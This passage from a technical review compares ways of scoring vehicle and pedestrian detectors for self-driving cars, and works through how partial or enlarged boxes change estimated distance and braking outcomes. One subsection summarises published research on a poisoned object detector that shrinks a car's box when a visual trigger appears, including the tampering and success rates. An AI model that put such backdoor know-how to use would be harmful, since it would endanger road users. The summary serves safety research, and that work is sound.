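The usual reply is that a false stop does less harm than a miss. Bansal and colleagues make a stronger version of this claim but offer no crash data for it. The reply is persuasive for a single event. If a needless stop causes a rear-end collision, the people in both cars have seat belts and a metal body around them, while a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h has no such protection. A motorcyclist who runs into the braking car has none either. But how often each event happens also matters. If a needless stop did on average a thousandth of the harm of hitting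 a pedestrian, enlarging the boxes would do more harm than good once it caused more than a thousand such stops for every collision it prevented. Neither Andéol and colleagues nor Timans and colleagues measure this; they report the size of the boxes but not how a car responds to them.

A planner can reduce the harm from false obstacles by braking gently while there is room. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, a car at 50 km/h can stop within 80 m by braking at only 1.3 m/s², and in the example above the driver behind would avoid a collision even if the car ahead braked at 3 m/s². Since a fixed pixel margin exaggerates widths most at long range, many of the false obstacles it creates will appear while gentle braking is still enough, and will disappear as the car gets closer. A margin proportional to the box adds the same width at any distance. For example, stretching the box of a 2.5 m wide truck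 by a factor of 1.58 adds 0.7 m on each side. If the truck is driving in the middle of a neighbouring lane 3.5 m wide, its box extends about 0.2 m into the car's lane until the car has passed.

Containment also applies equally to every side of the box, though some sides matter more for safety. Extending a pedestrian's box above his head doesn't protect him, and can make him seem closer if the software infers distance from height. Extending it on the side away from the road doesn't help a passing car avoid him. Only the margin towards the car's path keeps the car from hitting his shoulder, and the same margin causes needless braking.

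## The view that only the nearest surface and the car's response count

A car usually approaches an object from one side, and an error on that side matters more than the same error elsewhere. Suppose a 10 m lorry has stopped in the car's lane with its rear 30 m ahead. The car can still stop in the right place if the detector's box leaves out the front 2 m of the lorry. But if the box leaves out the rear 2 m, a planner that aims to stop 1 m short of every box will choose a stopping point 1 m inside the lorry.

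Researchers who hold the third view want a detector's score to reflect this difference. Some measure the box's error at the surface nearest the car. Others compare the plans the car makes or count its collisions.

### Support Distance Error

Deng and colleagues, who work at Waymo and Google, proposed a geometric measure called Support Distance Error (SDE). Looking at the scene from above, they draw one line through the centre of the car in the direction it is heading and another at right angles to it. An object's lateral distance is the shortest distance from its boundary to the heading line, and the planner needs it for steering. The longitudinal distance is the shortest distance from the boundary to the crossing line, and the planner needs it for choosing a speed. The errors are:

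SDE_lat = true lateral distance − predicted lateral distance

SDE_lon = true longitudinal distance − predicted longitudinal distance

SDE = the larger of |SDE_lat| and |SDE_lon|

The error is negative when part of the object sticks out of the box on the side that matters, and positive when the box extends beyond the object.

The head-to-waist box around the pedestrian in the middle of the lane has no error on this measure if the software has his position right. If he stands at the edge of the lane and the box leaves out 10 cm of his nearer shoulder, the lateral error is −10 cm. SDE is therefore consistent with Xiang and Mittal's view of the first pedestrian and Cheng and colleagues' view of the second.

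Deng and colleagues' score can still miss a dangerous gap in a detection, because it depends on the car's path. Suppose a trailer blocks the whole road and the detector boxes only the 2 m of it directly ahead. The heading line crosses both the trailer and the box, so both lateral distances are zero, and the longitudinal distances match too. The box is good enough for a car that brakes, but a car that steers around it will hit the rest of the trailer. By default, the method uses the path the car actually drove. It also accepts other intended paths, and a developer would need to include the swerve among them to expose this error.

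The nearest surface also changes as the car moves. The front of the stopped lorry does not matter to a car waiting behind it, but the car must avoid it when moving back into the lane after overtaking. Deng and colleagues therefore also calculate SDE at later moments. They move the predicted box along with the object's true motion and measure the distances from the car's position some seconds later.

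Experiments by Deng and colleagues show why the hidden side can't be ignored. They replaced the boxes of PV-RCNN, a lidar detector, with outlines drawn tightly around the visible lidar points. This reduced the mean error from 10.7 to 9.0 cm within 5 m of the car but increased it from 20.7 to 26.6 cm at 20–40 m, probably because the points are sparser there and other objects hide more of the surface. The outlines also got worse quickly when they measured from the car's later positions. They then trained a network to estimate the whole outline, including the hidden sides. It did better than the boxes at every range, and its error at 20–40 m was 15.2 cm.

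Deng and colleagues measured each object's true surface by combining lidar points from every frame in which it appeared. Compared with that surface, even the annotators' boxes had a mean error of 5.9 cm within 5 m and 13.2 cm at 20–40 m, and their corners often stuck out beyond a vehicle's real shape. A detector that reproduced these boxes perfectly would still have more than half of PV-RCNN's error.

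### Two boxes with the same IoU

SDE looks only at distances to the boundary. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the familiar overlap score and give more weight to the parts of the object near the car. Each point in the ground-truth box G gets the weight

w = (distance from the car to the centre of G / distance from the car to the point)^α

where α is a number that the developer chooses. At α = 0 all weights are 1, and a larger α favours the near side more strongly. If W stands for an area in which every point counts according to its weight, the score for a predicted box P is

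EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G))

The name stands for Ego-Centric IoU, where "ego" is the usual term for the self-driving car. The score reaches 1 only for a perfect match, so it still penalises oversized boxes.

A third measure, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), comes from Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *USC*. It requires a predicted cuboid to cover the object as seen from the car, and it checks this with two tests:

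- **In the image.** Software projects the eight corners of the predicted and true cuboids into the camera image and draws an upright rectangle around each set. The predicted rectangle must contain the true one.
- **From above.** The closest point of the predicted box must be no farther from the car than the closest point of the true box. The sides of the two boxes that face the car must not cross either. A box standing at the wrong angle can have one corner close enough and still leave another part of the object exposed.

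One problem with testing containment only in the image is that a huge box far behind the object could pass, since it could fill the same part of the picture. Testing the view from above as well rules this out.

For a graded score, Liao and colleagues multiply coverage in the image by an average distance ratio (ADR). They take three points on each box, namely the closest point and the leftmost and rightmost corners visible from the car. For each point they calculate

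r = true distance / max(predicted distance, true distance)

and ADR is the geometric mean of the three ratios. It is 1 if none of the predicted points is too far away.

For the stopped lorry, 2.5 m wide and directly ahead, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Box without the far 2 m | Box without the near 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| IoU from above | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coverage from above | 0.80 | 0.80 |
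| SDE | 0 m | 2 m |
| EC-IoU with α = 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| USC score | 1.00 | 0.82 |

IoU and coverage cannot distinguish the harmless box from the one that puts the stopping point inside the lorry. The other three measures can, though EC-IoU does so less clearly at longer distances. With the lorry at 100 m, the two boxes would get EC-IoU scores of 0.81 and 0.78, even though the near end of the dangerous box is still off by 2 m. Such a small difference is reasonable if the detector has time to correct the box before the car has to brake.

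The three measures give different results for a box that is too close to the car. If the lorry's box has the right size but is 2 m too close, its SDE is 2 m, the same as for a box 2 m too far away. Deng and colleagues drop the sign by default so that boxes that are too close are penalised, since a planner may brake suddenly for one and the car behind may then hit the self-driving car. The USC score for the same box is a perfect 1, and it would still be 1 if the box were 20 m too close, even though a car at 50 km/h would then brake as hard as it could for a lorry it had ample room to stop for.

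The head-to-waist box fails USC, as it fails containment. Liao and colleagues justify the image test by the risk of hitting an object's sides. That risk is a reason to require a box to cover the object's full width, but it doesn't justify requiring the full height.

### Do the scores predict collisions?

Deng and colleagues compared SDE with IoU on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. They enlarged the car's own outline by 80% so that it would overlap some of the objects it had passed, and counted each overlap as a collision. Then they checked whether PV-RCNN's boxes produced the same collisions as the objects' lidar points. The mean IoU was almost the same when the boxes and points gave the same result (0.903) as when only one of them produced a collision (0.904). The mean SDE was 11.4 cm when the results matched and 16.2 cm when they didn't.

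This is good evidence against IoU. It is weaker evidence for SDE because the test is nearly circular. Overlap with the enlarged car depends on the position of the object's near boundary, which SDE also measures. The test also involved no real crashes or changes in a real car's behaviour.

Liao and colleagues went further and let a simulated car brake. In Prescan, a driving simulator, the car drove through a car park to its parking slot while a pedestrian crossed its path. They varied the type of pedestrian, the walking speed, the moment of crossing and the lighting. The car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. They tested twelve camera-based detectors, ten of them fine-tuned versions of a model called PGD, and ran each one 100 times.

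They then calculated the correlation between the detectors' scores and their collision rates. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a public set of driving recordings, combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
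| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and mean USC | 0.925 |

The USC score alone was hardly better than NDS. The combination did best, and Liao and colleagues attribute this to the runs in which the detector missed the pedestrian completely. USC scores only boxes that have a matching object, so it has to be combined with a metric that counts misses.

Twelve detectors are too few to rank the scores with confidence. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.925 from twelve independent cases has a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.806 has a range of about 0.43 to 0.94. The detectors also weren't independent, since most started from the same model. Liao and colleagues publish the correlations without the collision rates, so readers can't tell how often any of these cars hit the pedestrian.

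The braking rule also limits the result, because the simulated car brakes for any box at roughly the right distance, however little of the pedestrian the box covers. The simulation is therefore close to the situation Xiang and Mittal had in mind, where the only decision is whether to stop. It cannot show whether a box that leaves part of the pedestrian's side uncovered leads to collisions when a car steers past.

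In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues repeat these correlations and apply the measures to more detectors, comparing nine camera, lidar and combined models on nuScenes. PGD and BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, did well on the usual scores but less well on USC. So a developer who chose a detector by mAP alone might not get the one with the safest boxes.

The paper's clearest example involves cars that share data with roadside sensors. With lidar alone, adding the roadside data raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5% for objects visible from the car. When Liao and colleagues replaced IoU with EC-IoU in the calculation, nearly all of that gain disappeared, and mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The system with roadside data found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car. With cameras and lidar together, most of the gain remained under EC-IoU.

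Liao and colleagues also try to estimate collisions from such scores. For an intersection with an expected 5.48 collisions a year, they assume a correlation of −0.8 between score and collisions and estimate that roadside sensors would reduce the number to 2.67. They admit that the assumptions are strong. Their formula subtracts 1.2 times the square root of the expected number from that number, so it gives −0.2 collisions a year for an intersection that expects one.

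### Weighing a miss by its consequences

The geometric measures show how bad an error is for one object but not which objects matter most, so other researchers have built composite scores that also account for speed, distance and the type of road user.

The safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) multiplies ordinary detection and tracking scores by penalties. One penalty depends on how long the system takes to detect an object that has come dangerously close. Another depends on the likely result of a collision with an object the system missed, and ranges from a factor of 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for probable death. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported nothing false, so its precision was 100%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the car could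 have hit at a deadly speed.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) revises this approach and adds lane detection. It weights each missed object by how soon or how closely it will meet the car and by how severe the injuries would be. For pedestrians, the severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents that uses the car's speed and the person's age. With the model's published coefficients, a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h has about a 5% chance of dying and an 80% chance of being killed or seriously injured. On EPSM's scale, the severity is 0.64, compared with 0.27 at 30 km/h. EPSM then counts the worst miss in a scene sixteen times as much as an ordinary one.

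In one simulated scene, the detector never detects a car that is about to hit the self-driving car from the left. The usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects. The object part of EPSM falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car approaches.

These scores are useful for finding dangerous misses but of little use for assessing partial detection. EPSM counts a vehicle as found if the box has an IoU of at least 0.7, and a pedestrian if it has an IoU of at least 0.5. Both of the lorry's boxes pass, including the one that leaves out the lorry's rear. A box around the upper 45% of a pedestrian counts as a complete miss, even if it would make the car stop.

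The scales also depend on judgement. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while Gamerdinger and colleagues call the same range "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. A developer can use such a score to compare two detectors in the same scenes, but no particular value proves that a vehicle is safe. Gamerdinger and colleagues warn that their metric cannot guarantee safety.

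### Comparing the car's plans

A planner already takes speed, distance and position into account, so a developer could use it to identify which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, a 2020 conference paper. They run a planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then measure how much the two plans differ. A missing piece of a box doesn't worsen the detector's score if the plan stays the same.

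The planner in this method gives probabilities for where the car will go, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an option given the true objects, q is its probability given the detections, and the sum runs over all options. The divergence is 0 when the plans are identical. For example, a planner that can only brake or drive on might give braking a probability of 90% with the true objects. If a poor box reduces that to 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability of braking drops to 10%, the divergence is 1.76.

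A large divergence doesn't always mean danger. Suppose the road is clear, the right plan gives driving on a probability of 90%, and a false detection lowers it to 10%. The divergence is 1.76, the same as for the missed pedestrian. The score measures how much the plan changed, so someone still has to judge whether the change made the plan worse.

The main objection is that the result depends on the planner. Deng and colleagues point out that different planning algorithms, or different ways of training them, may give inconsistent scores for the same detector. For example, a planner that always slows to a crawl beside parked cars may produce nearly the same plan whether or not the detector has found a person standing between them. The error would show up with a planner that drives faster. This is a serious problem for comparing detectors in general, but less of one for a company checking whether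 a detector suits its own car.

The method's results so far are also unimpressive. Liao and colleagues report that in a validation study by Schreier, Renz and colleagues, NDS, which uses no planner, tracked collision rates better than the planner-centric score did.

### Driving without boxes

Some planners use an occupancy grid instead of boxes. The grid divides the area around the car into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied. A lorry is a group of occupied cells, and partial detection means that some of its cells are wrongly marked as free. The third view applies easily to grids, since safe planning depends on correctly marking the occupied cells nearest the car's path. IoU with an annotator's box is much less relevant. An error at the lorry's near edge is just as dangerous as it is with boxes, because the planner may treat a cell wrongly marked as free as road.

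SparseDrive, an end-to-end model presented in 2025, keeps learned features for the objects around the car and uses them to predict motion and plan a path. It also learns to output 3D boxes, but a box that covers only part of an object doesn't prove that the features lack information about the rest.

Liao and colleagues tested whether better boxes on the near side would still help such a model. They added a penalty based on EC-IoU to the part of SparseDrive's training that concerns detection and left everything else unchanged. They trained each version ten times on nuScenes and averaged the results:

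| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30% with the stronger weighting, while the general detection score and tracking accuracy got slightly worse. In one scene where another vehicle cuts in, the retrained model slows down earlier than the original. Of these experiments, this one best supports the third view because it changes only how the model learns to place boxes and then evaluates the planned path.

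But the evaluation only checks whether the model's planned paths would have hit anything in recorded traffic. The other road users do not react to the plan, and the model's earlier mistakes do not change the situations it plans for later. Liao and colleagues also report only averages over the ten training runs, without the variation between them, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is for a difference of 0.033 percentage points.

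### What an average collision rate can hide

A rate of 0.078% means about one planned path in 1,280 ends in a collision. Most ordinary driving presents no danger. Bansal and colleagues found that none of their recorded objects posed an imminent risk. If one situation in 10,000 involves a child running out from between parked cars, and a model fails every time, those failures add only 0.01 percentage points to its collision rate, less than a third of the improvement that Liao and colleagues measured. A model could therefore improve on average while becoming worse at avoiding children.

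Developers can test such situations deliberately, as in the car-park simulation with the crossing pedestrian. Simulation puts no one at risk, but a detector may respond differently to a rendered person than to a real one. It also takes many runs to show that collisions are rare. A detector with no collisions in 100 simulated crossings could still have a true collision rate as high as about 3% in that situation.

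## What a smaller box does to estimated distance

A partial box is harmless only if the car still places the pedestrian at about the right distance. Neither partial overlap nor containment in the image guarantees that. How much a smaller box changes the distance depends on how the software calculates it. For the pedestrian 30 m ahead, the common methods give these results:

| Box | From its height | From where it meets the road | From lidar, radar or stereo |
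|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 30 m | 30 m | About 30 m |
| Upper half | 60 m | 80 m | About 30 m |
| Lower half | 60 m | 30 m | About 30 m |
| Whole body plus 6 pixels above and below | 25 m | 27 m | About 30 m |

### Distance from the height of the box

Under the pinhole relation, a box half the pedestrian's height doubles his estimated distance to 60 m, whichever half it covers. A box that covers a fraction k of the true height multiplies the estimated distance by 1/k. Even a box that leaves out only the lowest fifth of him, which meets Bansal and colleagues' 80% threshold, gives an estimate of 37.5 m.

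A complete box doesn't guarantee the right distance with this method, because people differ in height. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020), in *Perceiving Humans*, calculated the error that would remain if software measured every pedestrian perfectly in the image but assumed an average height. The error grows in proportion to distance and is about 1 m at 20 m. Their analysis only covers people aged 14 and over, and the distance to younger children is harder to estimate. If the software assumes a height of 1.75 m, even a perfect box around a 1.2 m tall child standing 30 m away gives a distance of almost 44 m.

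Some detectors estimate each object's real height instead of assuming one, but small errors still matter. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that an error of 0.1 m in the estimated height can shift the calculated distance by as much as 4 m. The paper's detector adds a learned correction and reports how uncertain the distance is. *MonoDGP* (2024) also starts from the height formula and trains a network to predict the remaining error. Such corrections can compensate for errors that recur in the training data, but they are unlikely to correct the 30 m error that results when a box loses half its height.

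### Distance from the point where the box meets the road

The second method assumes that the bottom edge of the box touches a flat road. If C is the camera's height and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom edge, then

d = f × C / y

The pedestrian's feet are 46.7 pixels below the horizon, so the software estimates his distance as 1,000 × 1.4 / 46.7 = 30 m. His waist is only 17.5 pixels below the horizon. If the box ends there, the software follows the line of sight past his waist to the road, 80 m from the car. If the box ends at or above the height of the camera, the software can't estimate a distance, because the line of sight never reaches the road.

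So which half is missing matters a great deal. With this method, a box around his legs gives the correct distance, but a box from head to waist gives a worse estimate than the height formula does. *Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (2019) uses the bottom edge to locate vehicles. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) estimates how closely cars pass a bicycle, and its model weights the bottom edge at 77% and the area of the box at 23%.

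The method can give the wrong distance even when the box is perfect. If the car's nose tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the horizon moves by about 9 pixels, and the pedestrian's estimated distance changes from 30 m to 25 m or 37 m, depending on the direction of the tilt.

*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the camera company Mobileye, combines the two methods. The system first calculates distance from the object's bottom edge and uses it to convert the object's size in pixels into metres. It averages this real size over many frames, then calculates distance from this average and the object's current size in the image. It uses width for vehicles and height for pedestrians, because a pedestrian's width changes as they move.

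The effect of a partial box on this combination would depend on which half of the pedestrian it covers and whether it was partial from the start. If the detector has boxed only his lower half from the start, the software learns a height of 0.875 m, and the distance stays right as long as the box keeps covering the same half. If it has boxed only his upper half, the software learns a height of 2.33 m and keeps placing him much too far away, though a check for implausible heights could catch this. If the box shrinks to half its height after the software has learned his true height, the estimated distance doubles to 60 m.

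Stein and colleagues also describe how to search the image for the line where a vehicle meets the road, often the edge of its shadow. Software that does this does not need to rely on the bottom edge of the detector's box.

### Distance measured directly

Distance measurements from lidar, radar and stereo cameras don't depend on the size of the box. Lidar times a pulse of light, radar does something similar with radio waves, and a stereo pair compares where an object appears in two cameras' images. With the focal length from the example and two cameras 30 cm apart, the chest and feet of the pedestrian at 30 m both shift by 10 pixels between the two images.

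Software still uses the box to pick out the measurements that belong to the person. The racing cars in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) estimate an object's distance as the most common distance among the lidar points inside the box. *An Efficient Probabilistic Solution to Mapping Errors in LiDAR-Camera Fusion* (2023) uses the median distance of a cluster of points, which is accurate as long as more than half of them lie on the object.

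A small box can even help here, because it takes in less background. *Towards Robust Perception for Assistive Robotics* (2024) uses only the points near the centre of each box. A larger box takes in more background. With the ratios from Cheng and colleagues' example, a box that fitted the pedestrian exactly would fill only 44% of the enlarged one. Software that took the median of all the points in the enlarged box could report the distance to the wall behind him.

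A half box also contains fewer points. If a lidar takes a measurement every 0.2° horizontally and vertically, the points are about 10 cm apart at 30 m. Roughly 80 fall on a pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 on half of him, which is still plenty. But many lidars have wider gaps between rows, and pedestrians are small targets. In *nuScenes* (2019), pedestrians have fewer lidar points on them than cars at the same distance. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidars, a bicycle about 20 m away received about as many points as a car at 40 m.

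Some systems also use the size of the box to match camera detections with lidar clusters. *An Efficient Approach to Generate Safe Drivable Space by LiDAR-Camera-HDmap Fusion* (2024) checks how well the camera's box overlaps the cluster in the image and whether a position estimated from the box's size agrees with the lidar. The half-height box does badly on both checks, with an IoU of about 0.5 and a height-based distance of 60 m when the lidar measures 30 m. If the software rejects the match, the pedestrian may remain on the map only as an unidentified obstacle, and the planner's rules for unknown objects determine whether the car stops.

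### Braking on the wrong distance

Suppose an emergency braking system brakes when its estimated time to collision falls to 1.5 s. At 50 km/h, that is an estimated distance of 20.8 m. If the box covers the whole pedestrian, the estimate is right. The car needs 20.7 m to stop, so it stops about 10 cm short of the pedestrian.

With the half-height box and the height formula, the estimate falls to 20.8 m only when he is 10.4 m away. The car covers 6.9 m of that before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 3.5 m and hits him at about 43 km/h. Other errors have these results:

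| Box and method | True distance when the system reacts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | 20.8 m | No impact |
| Upper 80%, from height | 16.7 m | 27 km/h |
| Full box on a 1.2 m child, from height | 14.3 m | 34 km/h |
| Half box, from height | 10.4 m | 43 km/h |
| Upper half, from the road | 7.8 m | 48 km/h |

With no box, the car would hit him at 50 km/h. The partial box is therefore better than a miss, as Xiang and Mittal's view implies, but only barely in the last two cases.

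A box that is too large makes the car brake early. Six extra pixels above and below the pedestrian raise the height of his box from 58.3 to 70.3 pixels, so the height formula gives a distance of about 25 m. The same braking system would react when he is 24.3 m away, and the car would stop 3.6 m short of him.

Enlarging a partial box to contain the whole pedestrian can correct one distance estimate but make another too short. When the box around his upper half is made three times as tall, its bottom edge reaches his feet, and the road method gives the correct 30 m. But the box is now one and a half times his height, so the height formula gives 20 m.

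### Time to collision from the growth of the box

An approaching object grows in the image, and software can calculate time to collision from this growth without knowing the distance:

Time to collision = height of the box / rate at which the height is growing

At 30 m, the pedestrian's image is 58.3 pixels tall and growing by 27 pixels a second. Dividing the height by the growth rate gives a time to collision of 2.16 s. A box around half of him is 29.2 pixels tall and grows by 13.5 pixels a second, which also gives 2.16 s. The missing fraction cancels out, as does his real height, so the method works equally well for a child. If he is standing still, multiplying the time by the car's speed gives the right distance. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues calculate time to collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

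This is the best argument for partial boxes in a car with a single camera, but it holds only if the detector boxes the same fraction of the pedestrian in every frame. Suppose the box covers all of him at 30 m and shrinks to 77% of his height over the next half second. In that time his image grows from 58 to 76 pixels tall, but the box stays at 58, so the software calculates that the car isn't getting any closer.

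The opposite change makes a collision seem sooner than it is. If the detector boxes half of the pedestrian at first and all of him half a second later, the box grows from 29 to 76 pixels. The time to collision calculated from those two frames is 0.3 s, but the true value is about 1.7 s. The car may therefore brake hard because its detector corrected a mistake.

Ordinary noise in the boxes causes smaller errors of the same kind. At ten frames a second, the pedestrian at 30 m grows by just under 3 pixels between frames, so an error of 3 pixels in one box can hide the growth or double it. To smooth out this noise, *Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications* (2020) fits a line through the heights or widths of the box over a series of frames, but this also delays the detection of real changes. *Binary TTC* (2021) trains a network to compare regions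 of two images and identify which have grown enough to indicate a collision within a given time, without using boxes.

### Boxes that an attacker has shrunk

Research on attacks has directly measured how smaller boxes affect estimated distance. *DECADE* (Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique, 2024) describes a small neural network, built for driver-assistance apps on phones, that estimates each detected object's distance from features of its box. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) tested this network with detectors whose training data the researchers had tampered with. These detectors behaved normally until a visual trigger appeared on a car, and then drew that car's box too small.

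The experiment used cars 10 to 60 m away in the KITTI images. To decide how small each box should be, Shahzad and colleagues fitted the relation

d = k / h + c

where h is the height of the box, and k and c are constants estimated from the data. They aimed to make each affected car appear 5 m farther away. After they had tampered with 4% of the eligible training examples, the attack on the YOLOv9m detector succeeded in 96% of cases. Success meant that the height of the predicted box was closer to the shrunken height than to the true one.

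The mean distance error for affected cars rose from 1.67 m to as much as 5.51 m. The maximum came from a detector trained with much more than 4% tampering, but detectors with an attack success rate of at least 95% generally had an error of about 5 m.

If c is zero, making a car at 30 m appear to be at 35 m takes only a 14% reduction in the height of its box. If the width shrinks in proportion, the box keeps 73% of its area. If it also lies within the true box, its IoU is 0.73, so it would count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. By Cao and colleagues' measure, which requires an object's box to disappear, the attack would have failed. The box would fail the containment test, and Deng and colleagues' measure would show the 5 m error if the software used this distance to place the car.

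Shahzad and colleagues measured errors in distance but tested no warnings, brakes or drivers, so they go too far when they write that a higher error is "guaranteed to cause traffic accidents". An error of 5 m still matters, because at 50 km/h it delays a warning by 0.36 s. Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study which found that half a second of extra warning could prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions. In the example with the 1.5 s braking system, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h after overestimating the pedestrian's distance by 5 m.

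Estimates based on boxes can be nearly as far off without an attack. The fitted curve had a mean error of 1.69 m for the selected cars and 3.04 m for the full data, which also included other object types and objects cut off by the image edge. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* cites errors of 10–16% of the distance for uncalibrated cameras on highways. At 30 m, that would be 3 to 5 m.

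### What production systems use

Mobileye's *Three reasons camera-first ADAS enables scalable automated driving* advertises that a single forward-facing camera can support pedestrian detection and meet core safety requirements. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) is therefore too sweeping about driver assistance when it states that production systems measure the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, laser scanners or stereo cameras. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) similarly lists lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors for advanced self-driving vehicles.

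Mobileye's more advanced systems combine several methods. The slides in Mobileye's *Engines Powering L2+ to L4* (2020) list four separate programs that turn detections in the image into positions in space. One uses a map, and VSI Labs (2019), a consultancy, describes the other three: a neural network that estimates distance, a model of the road surface that uses the place where a vehicle stands to calculate its distance, and "vidar", which compares views from several cameras to build a 3D map of the scene.

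The slides present vidar as a backup for objects that stick out above the road, such as an overhanging load, whose bottom edge is misleading. A box that ends at a pedestrian's waist causes the same problem, so vidar should also help there. For self-driving cars, Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a second system that uses radar and lidar to build its own complete model of the surroundings. The slides show which methods the company combines, but they give no distance errors for partial boxes, so they don't show how well the combination works.

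### How wrong the distance can be

A car can tolerate a wrong distance if it starts braking early enough. It still stops in time if

estimated distance / true distance ≤ distance at which the system reacts / stopping distance

For the system that reacts at 1.5 s, the right-hand side is 20.8 / 20.7, which leaves almost no room for error. Autoware's default emergency braking settings are far more cautious and trigger braking at an estimated 48 m. If the car can stop in 20.7 m, it will still stop in time with an estimate up to 2.3 times the true distance. A doubled estimate would delay braking until the pedestrian was 24 m away, and the car would still stop. With the head-to-waist box and the road method, the estimate is 2.7 times too large, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A system this cautious also has more opportunities to brake for things that turn out not to be in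 its way.

The premise that the distance is about right is therefore reasonable for a self-driving car with lidar, radar or stereo cameras, provided that enough measurements fall on the pedestrian and the software matches them to him. With a single camera and the road method, the premise holds if the box reaches his feet. It fails if the software estimates distance from the height of a box that covers only half his height, unless the car brakes early enough to absorb the error. Xiang and Mittal's claim needs to specify the sensors and the braking margin, because with the same partial box, one car can stop in time and another can hit the pedestrian at 43 km/h.

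## Distant and small objects, and the time left to brake

At 50 km/h, the example car has to react when the pedestrian is about 21 m away and 84 pixels tall. On a faster road it has to react while he is still far away and much smaller in the image. With the same camera, reaction time and braking force, the figures are:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Pedestrian's height at that distance | Distance overestimate if the box is 3 pixels too short |
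|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 84 pixels | 0.8 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 38 pixels | 4 m |
| 110 km/h | 82 m | 21 pixels | 13 m |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 16 pixels | 26 m |

At 82 m, half of the pedestrian is about 11 pixels tall. If software estimates distance from his full height in the image, a box 3 pixels too short puts him at 95 m and a box 3 pixels too tall puts him at 72 m. At 30 m, the same errors give 31.6 m and 28.5 m. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

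Suppose the car reacts when its estimated distance to the pedestrian equals its stopping distance, and the box stays 3 pixels too short. A car travelling at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. A car travelling at 110 km/h hits him at 43 km/h, although the box covers almost 90% of his height.

The same pixel error also reduces overlap more for a small box. If a box of the right size sits 3 pixels too far to one side, its IoU with the true box is 0.70 for a pedestrian half a metre wide at 30 m, but 0.34 at 82 m. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the box at 30 m counts as a detection, but the one at 82 m counts as a miss even though it is only 25 cm out of place.

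More than a decade ago, Dollár and colleagues linked a pedestrian's height in pixels to the time before a car reaches them. With their camera, a pedestrian 80 pixels tall was 1.5 s away from a car travelling at 55 km/h, and one 30 pixels tall was 4 s away. They concluded that detection mattered most between those sizes and that smaller pedestrians were less relevant. That is reasonable for city driving, but at 110 km/h the same 30-pixel pedestrian is only 2 s away, too close for the example car to stop. It has to detect the pedestrian at a smaller size, where even the study's annotators had trouble identifying people reliably.

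Infrared cameras have the same problem. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, present driving images from two infrared cameras. They expect that a car travelling at 100 km/h would need to detect a person from 50 m away if it reacted almost instantly. At that distance, they calculate that an adult is 29 pixels tall on one camera and 41 on the other, and a child 1 m tall is 16.5 and 23 pixels. With the example's reaction time and braking, the car would need to detect them from 69 m away, where the adult is 21 pixels tall on the first camera and the child is 12.

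### How often detectors find distant objects

Detectors rarely miss a pedestrian who is close to the car and in plain view. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians in a set of KITTI images. Those pedestrians were 13 m away on average, so the result is little evidence of how often the detector would miss one at 82 m.

Standard tests leave out many difficult cases. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), the usual test on CityPersons, a set of street images, counts only people at least 50 pixels tall. With the example camera, that excludes any 1.75 m pedestrian more than 35 m away, though the distance would be greater for a camera with finer resolution. By contrast, more than 35% of the people labelled in Arbez and colleagues' test images are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

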